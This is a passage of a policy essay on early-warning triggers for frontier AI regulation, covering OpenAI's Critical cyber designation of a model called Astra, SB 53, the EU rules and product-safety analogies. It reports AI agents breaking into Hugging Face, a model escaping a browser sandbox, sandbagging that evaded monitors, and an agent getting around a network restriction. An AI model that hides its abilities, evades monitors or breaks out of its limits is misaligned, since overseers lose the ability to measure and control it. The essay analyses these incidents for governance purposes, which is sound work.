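| September 3 | Released Astra, with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities |

The August 7 statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, came a day after OpenAI reached its conclusion. "Cannot rule out" is a deliberately weak standard of proof. Under it, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice with weapons.

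OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

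In response to the trigger, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, encrypted the stored copies of the model and required an alignment test before employees could use it. At release, it gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also told the public and the government. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios the company had done this voluntarily.

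But the trigger didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI released it 27 days after the first statement and two days after the designation. The framework doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model. The level determines which safeguards are required, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. No outside body had to approve the release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

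It is also doubtful that OpenAI stopped development as the framework describes. The framework calls for the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only work that didn't meet its new controls. That complies if those controls were the Critical standard. However, OpenAI hadn't published such a standard beforehand, so it was deciding what the level required when a model had probably already reached it. The 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, yet on August 18 the company was still describing the update as future work.

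The most disruptive step, the two-week training pause, seems to have had a different cause. In its September account, OpenAI links the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the need to secure its training systems, so a break-in apparently slowed the company more than a test result did.

The attack also shows that the capability threshold was too high or measured too little. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was rated High, one level below the rating that requires safeguards throughout development. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run that involved tools. A model that can't defeat well-defended systems everywhere can still do damage from an environment with a security flaw. The risk also depends on what the model can reach, which a test score doesn't measure.

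The trigger fired when the danger already existed, because Astra had these abilities by the time OpenAI tested it and may have had them for some time. The warning came before the public had access to Astra, but after the risk of theft or escape from OpenAI's own computers had begun.

### Tests that stop working

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the hardest question, or whether the next model is better. This mattered little for Astra, because experts could see what it did to a real browser. It matters more when a company relies on automated tests to decide whether experts need to examine a model at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions that the company has retired two older sets of tests for prompt injection, the use of hidden text to redirect a model, because recent models score too well on them.

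New tests take time and money to build. Experts must also understand a danger well enough to write questions about it, and such dangers become harder to find as models surpass the experts.

A model may also do worse on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A high score is still solid evidence, since a model that breaks into a browser must be able to do so, but a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. The company hasn't reported that Astra does this unprompted, but its monitors would have trouble detecting it.

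Sandbagging therefore weakens any future finding that a model is below a threshold, but it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI's framework recommends either finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or assuming a cautious upper estimate. The second option is safer, but a company in a hurry has a reason to choose a low estimate.

Tests of behaviour have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI built one such test around the most difficult tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

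### Companies that rewrite their own triggers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features the policies share include conditions for halting development and plans for periodic updates. Updates are necessary because thresholds written for the models of 2023 would be useless now, but they also let a company raise a threshold when its models get close to it.

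Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to keep it safe. Its revised policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival carries on, which may well be true. But the trigger now requires a company to have a significant lead as well as a dangerous model. When several companies have equally dangerous models, none has a significant lead, so a rule of this kind would stop none of them, even though stopping matters most in that situation.

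OpenAI's framework has had a narrower clause since 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 revision for a more sensible structure and for covering misaligned models inside the company. It also objected that the document generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which makes it "[not] much of a commitment".

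Companies can also pause when no rule requires it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Since the summer, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. That review is harder to avoid than a capability threshold because it doesn't depend on a particular score.

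### Which of these triggers are law

| Trigger | Binding rule for frontier models | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Legislators; the Commission can amend the EU figure |
| Tested capability | Developers must test in the EU, and must publish and follow a framework in California | The developer |
| Failed safeguards | In California, deception that materially raises catastrophic risk; most other failures only after an injury | Legislators |
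| Near misses | None in the EU or California | The developer, under the EU's voluntary Code |
| Trends | None in the EU or California | The developer |

Compute thresholds are the only early-warning triggers with a number fixed in law, but they track danger least well. Capability thresholds are partly binding. SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own thresholds, but the developer must then follow its published framework or face a penalty. It can change the framework, and even weaken a threshold, without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

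This duty has already led to one dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company now names the Frontier Governance Framework, whose tables describe the same dangerous abilities as the Preparedness Framework but omit the instruction to halt development at Critical, as its official document under SB 53. A regulator would probably struggle to enforce that instruction.

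OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed the next level, and the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor them, as described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Shared levels would remove the excuse that a rival is less careful. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text:

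perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct token 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better.

A developer can calculate perplexity during training, well before release. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from its internal code. Perplexity also shares a weakness with training compute, since it measures general ability and isn't tied to any path to harm. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the levels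 or what role governments would play.

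## The argument that mass-casualty thresholds act too late

Critics of harm figures argue that a rule built on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage can't prevent the disaster it describes. The complaint reached a general audience in October 2026, when Mother Jones called the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill alarming. Critics usually make it in a sentence or two, but it depends on five separate premises:

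1. Rules keyed to mass harm take effect only when the harm has happened, or when somebody has nearly proved that it will.
2. The time between the first sign of danger and the harm is shorter than the time the authorities need to respond.
3. Nobody can undo the harm or fully compensate for it.
4. Earlier signs of the harm exist, and people can recognise them.
5. Acting on those signs costs less than the harm it prevents.

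The first three are reasons not to wait, and the last two are reasons to think there is an alternative. Both groups matter because, for example, a late rule may be the best one available if nobody can recognise the early signs.

### Has the harm already happened?

The first premise is not true of every law with a harm figure. SB 53 and the state laws that copy its definition concern a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties, and the AEGIS draft's test for stopping a model also concerns future harm.

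The premise is much closer to the truth for incident reporting, where most of SB 53's categories and all but part of the EU's definition require actual harm. The developer also often can't see the harm, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Suppose a user gets working instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot and logs off. The developer has a record of the conversation but doesn't know what the user did next. Months later, a hospital in another country treats the victims without knowing that a model was involved, so it has no reason to call an AI regulator. A trigger that requires confirmed harm may never fire in this case, even after people have died.

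The same can happen when a large harm consists of many small ones. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. On their five-level severity scale, a single image might score two or three, while the whole episode would score four or five. A rule that assesses each image separately would never be triggered.

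The words "nearly proved" extend the premise to some rules about future harm. If a judge reads "imminent" narrowly, for example, the necessary evidence will usually appear only when an attack is almost under way, so a rule written for foreseeable harm works much like one that requires realised harm. The first premise therefore holds for some rules and fails for others, depending on whether they require realised harm and how much proof they demand, and the harm figure makes little difference.

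### Response time against lead time

The second premise concerns lead time. Where a developer must first report to the state, the earlier inequality gains a term:

time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to act < lead time

The table below covers a hypothetical three-day intrusion, as long as the Hugging Face break-in. The reporting times are SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, and the other figures are assumptions.

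| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the intrusion | 1 day | 1 day |
| It reports to the state | 15 days | 1 day |
| An agency reviews the report | 5 days | 1 day |
| A court decides | 10 days | 1 day |
| The developer shuts the model off | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Total | 32 days | Just over 4 days |

Both totals exceed three days, and the emergency column is already optimistic. A one-day court decision is possible, since a court can issue a temporary order under US workplace-safety law without first notifying the employer, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* on his blog thezvi. The detection figure is less realistic, because OpenAI identified its own agents only a week after the attack had ended.

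The developer's own monitors and staff therefore have to stop an intrusion that has already begun, and the law can only require the developer to have them in place beforehand.

The objection to the second premise is that a usable sign appears before the intrusion. A model that can break into a company on Saturday could probably have done so the week before, and a test might have shown it. Measured from the test, lead time can be weeks or months, and the question becomes how fast the danger grows while officials deliberate.

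*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a rough measure of the pace. AISI sets models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

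If the length doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

| Delay | d = 4.7 months | d = 5.7 months | d = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days, for the ordinary procedure above | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 6 months, from the signing of Illinois's SB 315 until it takes effect | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 24 months, from the EU AI Act's entry into force until the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 34 | 19 | 8 |

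A month of procedure matters little at this rate of growth. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability and officials need 32 days to act, the model's successors will by then handle tasks perhaps a sixth longer. Legislation is far slower. In the two years the EU took to bring its enforcement powers into effect, the tasks would have become 8 to 34 times as long. The second premise is therefore true of an attack in progress and of new legislation, but not of an order based on a test result when officials already have the power to issue it.

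These figures are less reliable than they look in the table. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results understate what the models can do, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

Recent models have also improved faster than the trend predicted. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do 16-minute tasks. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have reached eight-hour tasks about 23 months later, in August 2027. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI doesn't know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, a regulator who had planned around the February estimate would have been more than a year late.

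AISI also tested two versions of Mythos Preview. Only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, so a model can improve noticeably without being released under a new name. A rule that requires one test before each release could miss such an improvement.

The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. This is one executive's forecast and may well be wrong. Even if a law had passed the day he spoke, a delay like the one in Illinois would have kept it from taking effect until near the start of that six-to-12-month window.

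### Can anyone undo the harm?

The third premise is that an AI catastrophe would do damage that money cannot repair. The law tolerates late action when the damage is repairable. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, pays for the repair, and no official needs to approve each trip in advance.

The argument that mass-casualty thresholds act too late assumes that payment afterward cannot make up for the harm. This is true of deaths, and a developer might also be unable to pay. At the US Transportation Department's value of $13.7 million for a statistical life, 10,000 deaths come to $137 billion, more than most companies could pay. But the assumption is weak for the property half of the usual threshold. A $1 billion loss of factory equipment is terrible for the owner, but a large developer or its insurers could pay for it, and the owner could buy new machines. The argument is therefore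 much stronger for the threshold's 50-person casualty figure than for its $1 billion damage figure.

Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four questions, which are more useful than a simple yes or no: whether anyone can contain the problem, whether people can regain control of the system, whether they can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can return to how it was. When a hacked model steals patients' records, its developer can cut off its access and the hospital can replace its passwords, but nobody can make the records private again.

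Whether a trigger acts in time also depends on how the developer releases the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that users can also remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. A trigger that fires after the weights are published is therefore too late, even if it fires long before anyone is hurt.

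Mowshowitz argues that because AI could do irreversible harm, the government should take models down first and hold the hearing later. In his view, officials can weigh harms against benefits for ordinary workplace dangers, but advanced AI could bring permanent loss of control over the future. He also writes, however, that the government's stop of Anthropic's models in June permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. If so, a mistaken stop can also do irreversible harm. It is hard to believe that lost goodwill is as bad as thousands of deaths, but the third premise justifies a stop only where the possible harm is both irreversible and much larger than the harm from stopping.

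### Do small failures predict large ones?

The best-known support for the fourth premise comes from factories. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none:

300 : 29 : 1

Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, with small accidents at the base, and concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing those accidents. If the same were true of AI, hundreds of minor failures would come before each catastrophe, and regulators who counted them would have plenty of warning.

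Later researchers have found serious problems with Heinrich's ratio and its use. Nobody has been able to check his original records. More importantly, the ratio concerned accidents of the same kind, but many companies used it to compare different kinds. Workers strain their backs lifting boxes, but they die in falls, vehicle crashes and explosions. Better lifting technique will reduce back injuries but won't prevent those deaths.

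Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had relied on its improving injury rate as evidence that the plant was safe. That rate mostly reflected slips, cuts and strains, while the explosion came from an overfilled tower and neglected equipment. Saloniemi and Oksanen, in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), found that deaths in Finnish construction were more frequent when companies reported fewer accidents. This could be because fatal and minor accidents have different causes, or because of under-reporting, since a site where workers are afraid to report a sprained ankle may be dangerous in other ways.

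A small failure is therefore a useful warning only if it shares a cause with the large one, as the first Boeing 737 MAX crash did with the second. For AI, that excludes many of the most common failures. A rise in court cases invented by chatbots, for example, doesn't make an engineered pandemic more likely. An agent that gets around a network restriction to finish its coding task is a better warning, because the same behaviour in a more capable model could lead to a serious escape. A regulator who added both to one count of "AI incidents" would learn very little from the total. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by combining incidents only if they have a common root cause.

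Even good precursors are easier to recognise afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues observe that automated monitoring can produce so many alerts that checking them is a heavy burden, and that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria for referring incidents to an international body, and the criteria screened out an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which somebody had failed to pass on a credible warning. Those exclusions may be right for an international body, since a national police force can handle one plot, but they also show that a sign can look important in isolation and still fail a reasonable test.

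Some signs need much less interpretation. The same framework calls for immediate escalation after any of three events, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody extracts a model's weights, or the developer loses control. Gomez and colleagues argue that early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The second of these conditions is the hardest to meet, because a stolen model might go unused for years.

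The fourth premise holds for this short list of events and for dangerous abilities that evaluators can test, but it fails for dangers nobody has thought of and is doubtful for slow changes across millions of users. For slow changes, Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach used by banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could likewise respond to an abnormal rise in psychological harm among chatbot users, but only after developers had agreed on how to measure such harm.

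### What a clean record is worth

People have used powerful models for years without a mass-casualty disaster, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems.

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of disaster and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of such a record satisfies

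(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, for small *p* this gives

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If companies had released 300 frontier models without a disaster, the record would still be compatible with a risk of 1 percent per release. At 100 releases a year, a 1 percent risk would mean an average of one disaster a year. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the industry would need 30,000 releases without a disaster.

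The real position is probably worse, because the trials aren't alike. A 2023 model that couldn't help with a cyberattack provides almost no evidence about a 2026 model that can. If only the latest 20 models are comparable, the bound is around 15 percent.

This doesn't show that the risk is 1 percent or 15 percent, because one would also expect a clean record if it were one in a million. The record can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, so it doesn't refute the case for early action or support predictions of catastrophe.

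Precursors help because they are more common than disasters. If every disaster of a certain kind begins with an escape from a test environment, then

P(disaster) = P(escape) × P(disaster | escape)

If 1,000 test runs produce 20 escapes and no disasters, the developer can estimate the chance of an escape at about 2 percent per run. The disaster count alone only puts the risk of disaster below 0.3 percent per run. If one escape in 500 led to disaster, that risk would be one in 25,000. But nobody has measured how often AI escapes lead to disaster, and Heinrich's ratio can't supply that figure. Counting escapes can still show whether the risk is rising or falling well before anyone can say how large it is.

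### The case for waiting

The opposing view is that safety rules work best after people have seen how a technology fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report takes no side on policy.

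The February 2026 report drew on research published before December 2025 and described AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks of about half an hour. By May, AISI was reporting success on eight-hour hacking tasks. The two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, but a legislator who relied on the report would have had an outdated picture within months.

History seems to support waiting for a disaster before regulating, or at least governments have usually done so. The US Congress did this with steamboats. In April 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. In July 1852, at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later. In 1865, the *Sultana*, which was overloaded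 and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed perhaps 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

Each law improved on the one before. The 1838 law required "suitable" lifeboats and left local inspectors to decide what was safe. The 1852 law specified boiler materials and a pressure test, and required licences for pilots and engineers. The 1871 law dealt with weak enforcement, which had let the *Sultana* sail. Legislators in 1838 could hardly have written the 1871 law, because they didn't yet know which parts of their own law would fail.

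The same history also supports the critics. The improvement took 33 years and thousands of deaths. The 1838 law was vague even though it followed a disaster, so legislators don't learn what to write from a disaster alone. They learned at least as much from seeing their own rules fail, which was possible only because they had already passed some.

Food and drug law offers a more direct comparison. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's slaughterhouses, Congress passed two laws. The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors in the plants to check meat before it was sold. The Pure Food and Drug Act let companies sell medicines without first showing they were safe, so officials mostly had to find bad products on the market and prove a violation. In 1937, a company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as an elixir, killing more than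 100 people. Officials could seize the product mainly because "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

The best historical evidence for caution about regulating early is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines of 12 or 14 tons, after members had heard about fatal accidents. The rules still applied to cars weighing about a ton until 1896, when Parliament dropped the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour. Some historians blame the delay for Britain's late start in car manufacturing. A compute threshold could easily stay in force in the same way after the technology it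 was written for has changed.

But Parliament erred more by taking three decades to correct the law than by acting early. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before any such experiment was known to have hurt anyone. The institutes relaxed the rules within a few years as experience accumulated, and they didn't need a vote in Congress to do so. Early rules are much less dangerous when an agency can revise them. Anthropic's AEGIS draft is weak on this point because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, as Hashim notes.

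Waiting also has a political advantage, because laws that follow a disaster have public support, while legislators often weaken laws against dangers that voters haven't seen. California's legislature removed most of SB 53's early reporting duties in September 2025, and OpenAI asked for a stronger law only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an attack in which nobody was known to have died. A near miss can therefore change minds as a disaster does, with far less harm, if the public hears about it.

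The case for waiting to regulate is persuasive against detailed technical requirements, which could lock in the wrong safeguard for years, but it gives almost no reason to delay collecting evidence. A duty to report stolen weights or escaped agents commits a government to very little, and legislators would need those reports to write better rules later. If a government waits for evidence without requiring anyone to report near misses, it will wait longer than it has to.

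### Which thresholds the argument defeats

The fifth premise, that early action is not too burdensome, depends on the number of false alarms and the burden of each, which a later calculation covers. The premise is easiest to support for reporting, because an unnecessary report takes a few hours of work. With only the first four premises, the argument succeeds against some uses of a severity threshold but not others.

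The argument succeeds against rules that require reporting of a recognisable danger only after it causes harm. SB 53's treatment of weight theft and loss of control is the clearest example. Both events are easy to describe, the harm that follows may be irreversible, and a report after the first injury may come too late to prevent the second. SB 53 requires only one injury, but this makes little difference because the problem is requiring any injury before a report.

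The argument also holds against a power to stop a model only after people have died, such as the ten-death condition in the AI Kill Switch Act when no other condition applies. It holds against a standard of imminent risk only if courts require evidence of a particular attack. If courts accept evidence that a model has a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards, officials can act on test results, and the harm threshold only excludes smaller dangers.

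The argument that mass-casualty thresholds act too late fails against SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk when the definition is used to guide planning, because the planning duty applies before any harm occurs. An argument for lowering the figure from 50 people to 10 would be about which dangers deserve attention rather than timing.

Severity thresholds also make sense for decisions made after a disaster, such as how large a fine should be or whether to hold a public inquiry. They remain useful in reporting rules as a backstop. Since people can recognise only some precursors, a law with only early-warning triggers would not require a report of a disaster that began in a way nobody had foreseen.

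## Thresholds in product safety law

American consumer product law already combines an early-warning trigger with a harm count as a backstop. A company must tell the government about a defect that could injure people, and must separately report once it has lost or settled three lawsuits over deaths or grave injuries. The rules for cars and medical devices also depend more on the defect than on the number of victims, although they collect evidence differently.

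### A defect that could hurt somebody

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates toys, furniture, appliances and most other household goods in the United States. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, applies to any manufacturer, distributor or retailer that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has one of these problems:

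- It breaks a federal safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which CPSC has relied.
- It has a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard".
- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The company must then inform CPSC immediately. A defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk or other factors. The section sets no minimum number of victims, so a company must report evidence of a defect that could create such a risk even if nobody has been hurt.

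CPSC's interpretation of the duty, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), gives examples of what counts as a defect. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective if it could catch on a power line while still within reach of somebody on the ground. A power tool without adequate instructions can be defective even if nobody has reported an injury. A knife isn't defective for being sharp, because it would be useless otherwise. A single defective unit can be enough to trigger the duty if the possible injury is serious, but a few units that could hardly hurt anyone normally don't trigger it.

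The statute doesn't define "serious injury", but CPSC has listed injuries it presumes to be serious, including broken bones, concussions, cuts that need stitches, and any injury that keeps somebody away from work or school for more than a day. SB 53 uses the same phrase but doesn't include such a list.

The defect test is still much vaguer than a harm figure. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a wobbly ladder creates a "substantial" risk. CPSC therefore urges companies to report when in doubt, which is reasonable because a report doesn't commit the company to a recall. The company can deny in the report that its product is defective, and CPSC generally has to keep the report confidential. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, many reports lead to no corrective action.

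The CPSC cannot order a recall based on a report alone. It must usually hold a hearing first and determine that the product presents a substantial hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that the agency therefore usually tries to negotiate a voluntary recall before seeking to order one. In urgent cases, it can go to court.

### How long a company may investigate

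A company has 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. If it isn't sure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. CPSC also allows up to five working days for news to travel from the employee who receives it to the person responsible for reporting. Together these come to

5 + 10 + 1 = 16 working days

or a little over three weeks. The first complaint can start the process, and a company may not wait for a complete or accurate estimate of the risk.

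A company also gains no legal advantage by failing to investigate, because CPSC treats it as knowing whatever a reasonable company would have found by investigating complaints with due care. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that a duty based on findings of danger gives a company a reason to avoid finding any. But CPSC still has to learn of the danger from someone before it can ask what the company should have known.

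### Counting lawsuits

Under Section 37 of the same Act, by contrast, a manufacturer must report when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of a product end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment. Congress added this section in 1990 amid concern that companies were underreporting hazards, according to LexBlog.

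A lawsuit count is easy to check but can give odd results. The two-year periods are fixed, and one ends on December 31, 2026. If a company settles two fatal cases over the same heater that month and two more in January 2027, neither period reaches three, so section 37 requires no report. Several lawsuits over one incident also count as one under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Where to report* (2010), so a heater that burns down a nursing home and kills 60 people counts once. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the opposite gap, since 60 deaths in separate incidents wouldn't reach its threshold.

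The count is also slow, because three families have to suffer a death or a grave injury, find lawyers and finish their cases, which can take several years. In its regulations, CPSC describes section 37 as a supplement to section 15(b) and expects companies to have reported many of these hazards long before. Section 37 is a reasonable backstop in that role, because a company that has settled three such cases can hardly claim that it didn't know of a problem.

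### The Peloton Tread+

The exercise company Peloton began selling a treadmill called the Tread+ in September 2018. The belt could pull people, pets and objects under the back of the machine and trap them there. CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), which contains the settlement agreement, gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Peloton starts to receive reports of entrapment |
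| Into 2019 | More reports arrive, some with injuries; Peloton starts moving a warning label to the rear and studies adding a guard |
| March 3, 2021 | Peloton learns that a six-year-old child has died under a Tread+ |
| March 4, 2021 | Peloton reports to CPSC |
| April 17, 2021 | CPSC warns the public to stop using the treadmill |
| May 5, 2021 | Peloton and CPSC announce a recall |

By the day of its report, Peloton had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the treadmill, including the child's death and 13 injuries.

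The settlement doesn't specify when the duty to report arose. If the complaints of December 2018 were enough to trigger it, the time to investigate would have run out in January 2019, about 26 months before Peloton reported. If the duty arose only at the end of 2019, the report was about 14 months late. Peloton's work on the label and the guard makes the earlier part of that range more plausible, because CPSC's regulations list safety-related design changes among the information a company should evaluate. But Peloton settled without admitting a violation, so no court decided when the duty arose.

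A trigger based on deaths would have come far too late here. Peloton finally reported after the first death, so in this case it acted as if the threshold were one death. In a statement published by CPSC, a commissioner argued that the child might still be alive if Peloton had reported on time. That is plausible but uncertain. The recall came 62 days after the report. If Peloton had reported in January 2019 and the recall had taken just as long, it would have come almost two years before the death. However, CPSC might have moved more slowly without a death, and owners don't always respond to recalls. In another statement, about the recall agreement, CPSC's leadership complained that the law often forces the agency to negotiate with a company for weeks before it can warn the public.

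Peloton agreed to pay $19,065,000, of which $16,025,000 was for the late report and the rest was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The late-report penalty was the legal maximum at the time for a related series of violations, and it works out to $128 for each of the roughly 125,000 treadmills sold. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) raised the maximum to $17,150,000 from January 2022.

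A company can pay nearly as much when there are no reported deaths. In August 2026, another treadmill maker, Johnson Health Tech Trading, agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report problems with its treadmills, an offence that does not depend on how many people are eventually hurt. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes at least 874 reports of treadmills suddenly stopping or changing speed, including 71 injuries, and mentions no deaths.

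Smaller penalties don't always prevent repeated failures. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, notes that Johnson had already paid two penalties for similar failures. The Office of Senator Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) argues that harsher penalties would lead companies to invest more in safety.

### Severity and probability in the EU

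The EU's main law on consumer goods is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation. It classifies every product that is not safe as dangerous. According to the text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, a safe product presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

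A manufacturer that believes it has sold a dangerous product must correct the problem and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. It must separately report accidents in which its product kills or seriously harms somebody. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU* describes a single web portal for both kinds of report. The duty to report accidents has a severity threshold of one victim, and it alerts the authorities to dangers that the manufacturer failed to recognise.

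National authorities warn one another about dangerous products through a system called Safety Gate. They must use it when they act against a product that presents a "serious risk", meaning one that needs rapid intervention. The regulation's definition includes risks whose effects aren't immediate, which avoids the dispute over the word "imminent" in the American AI bills.

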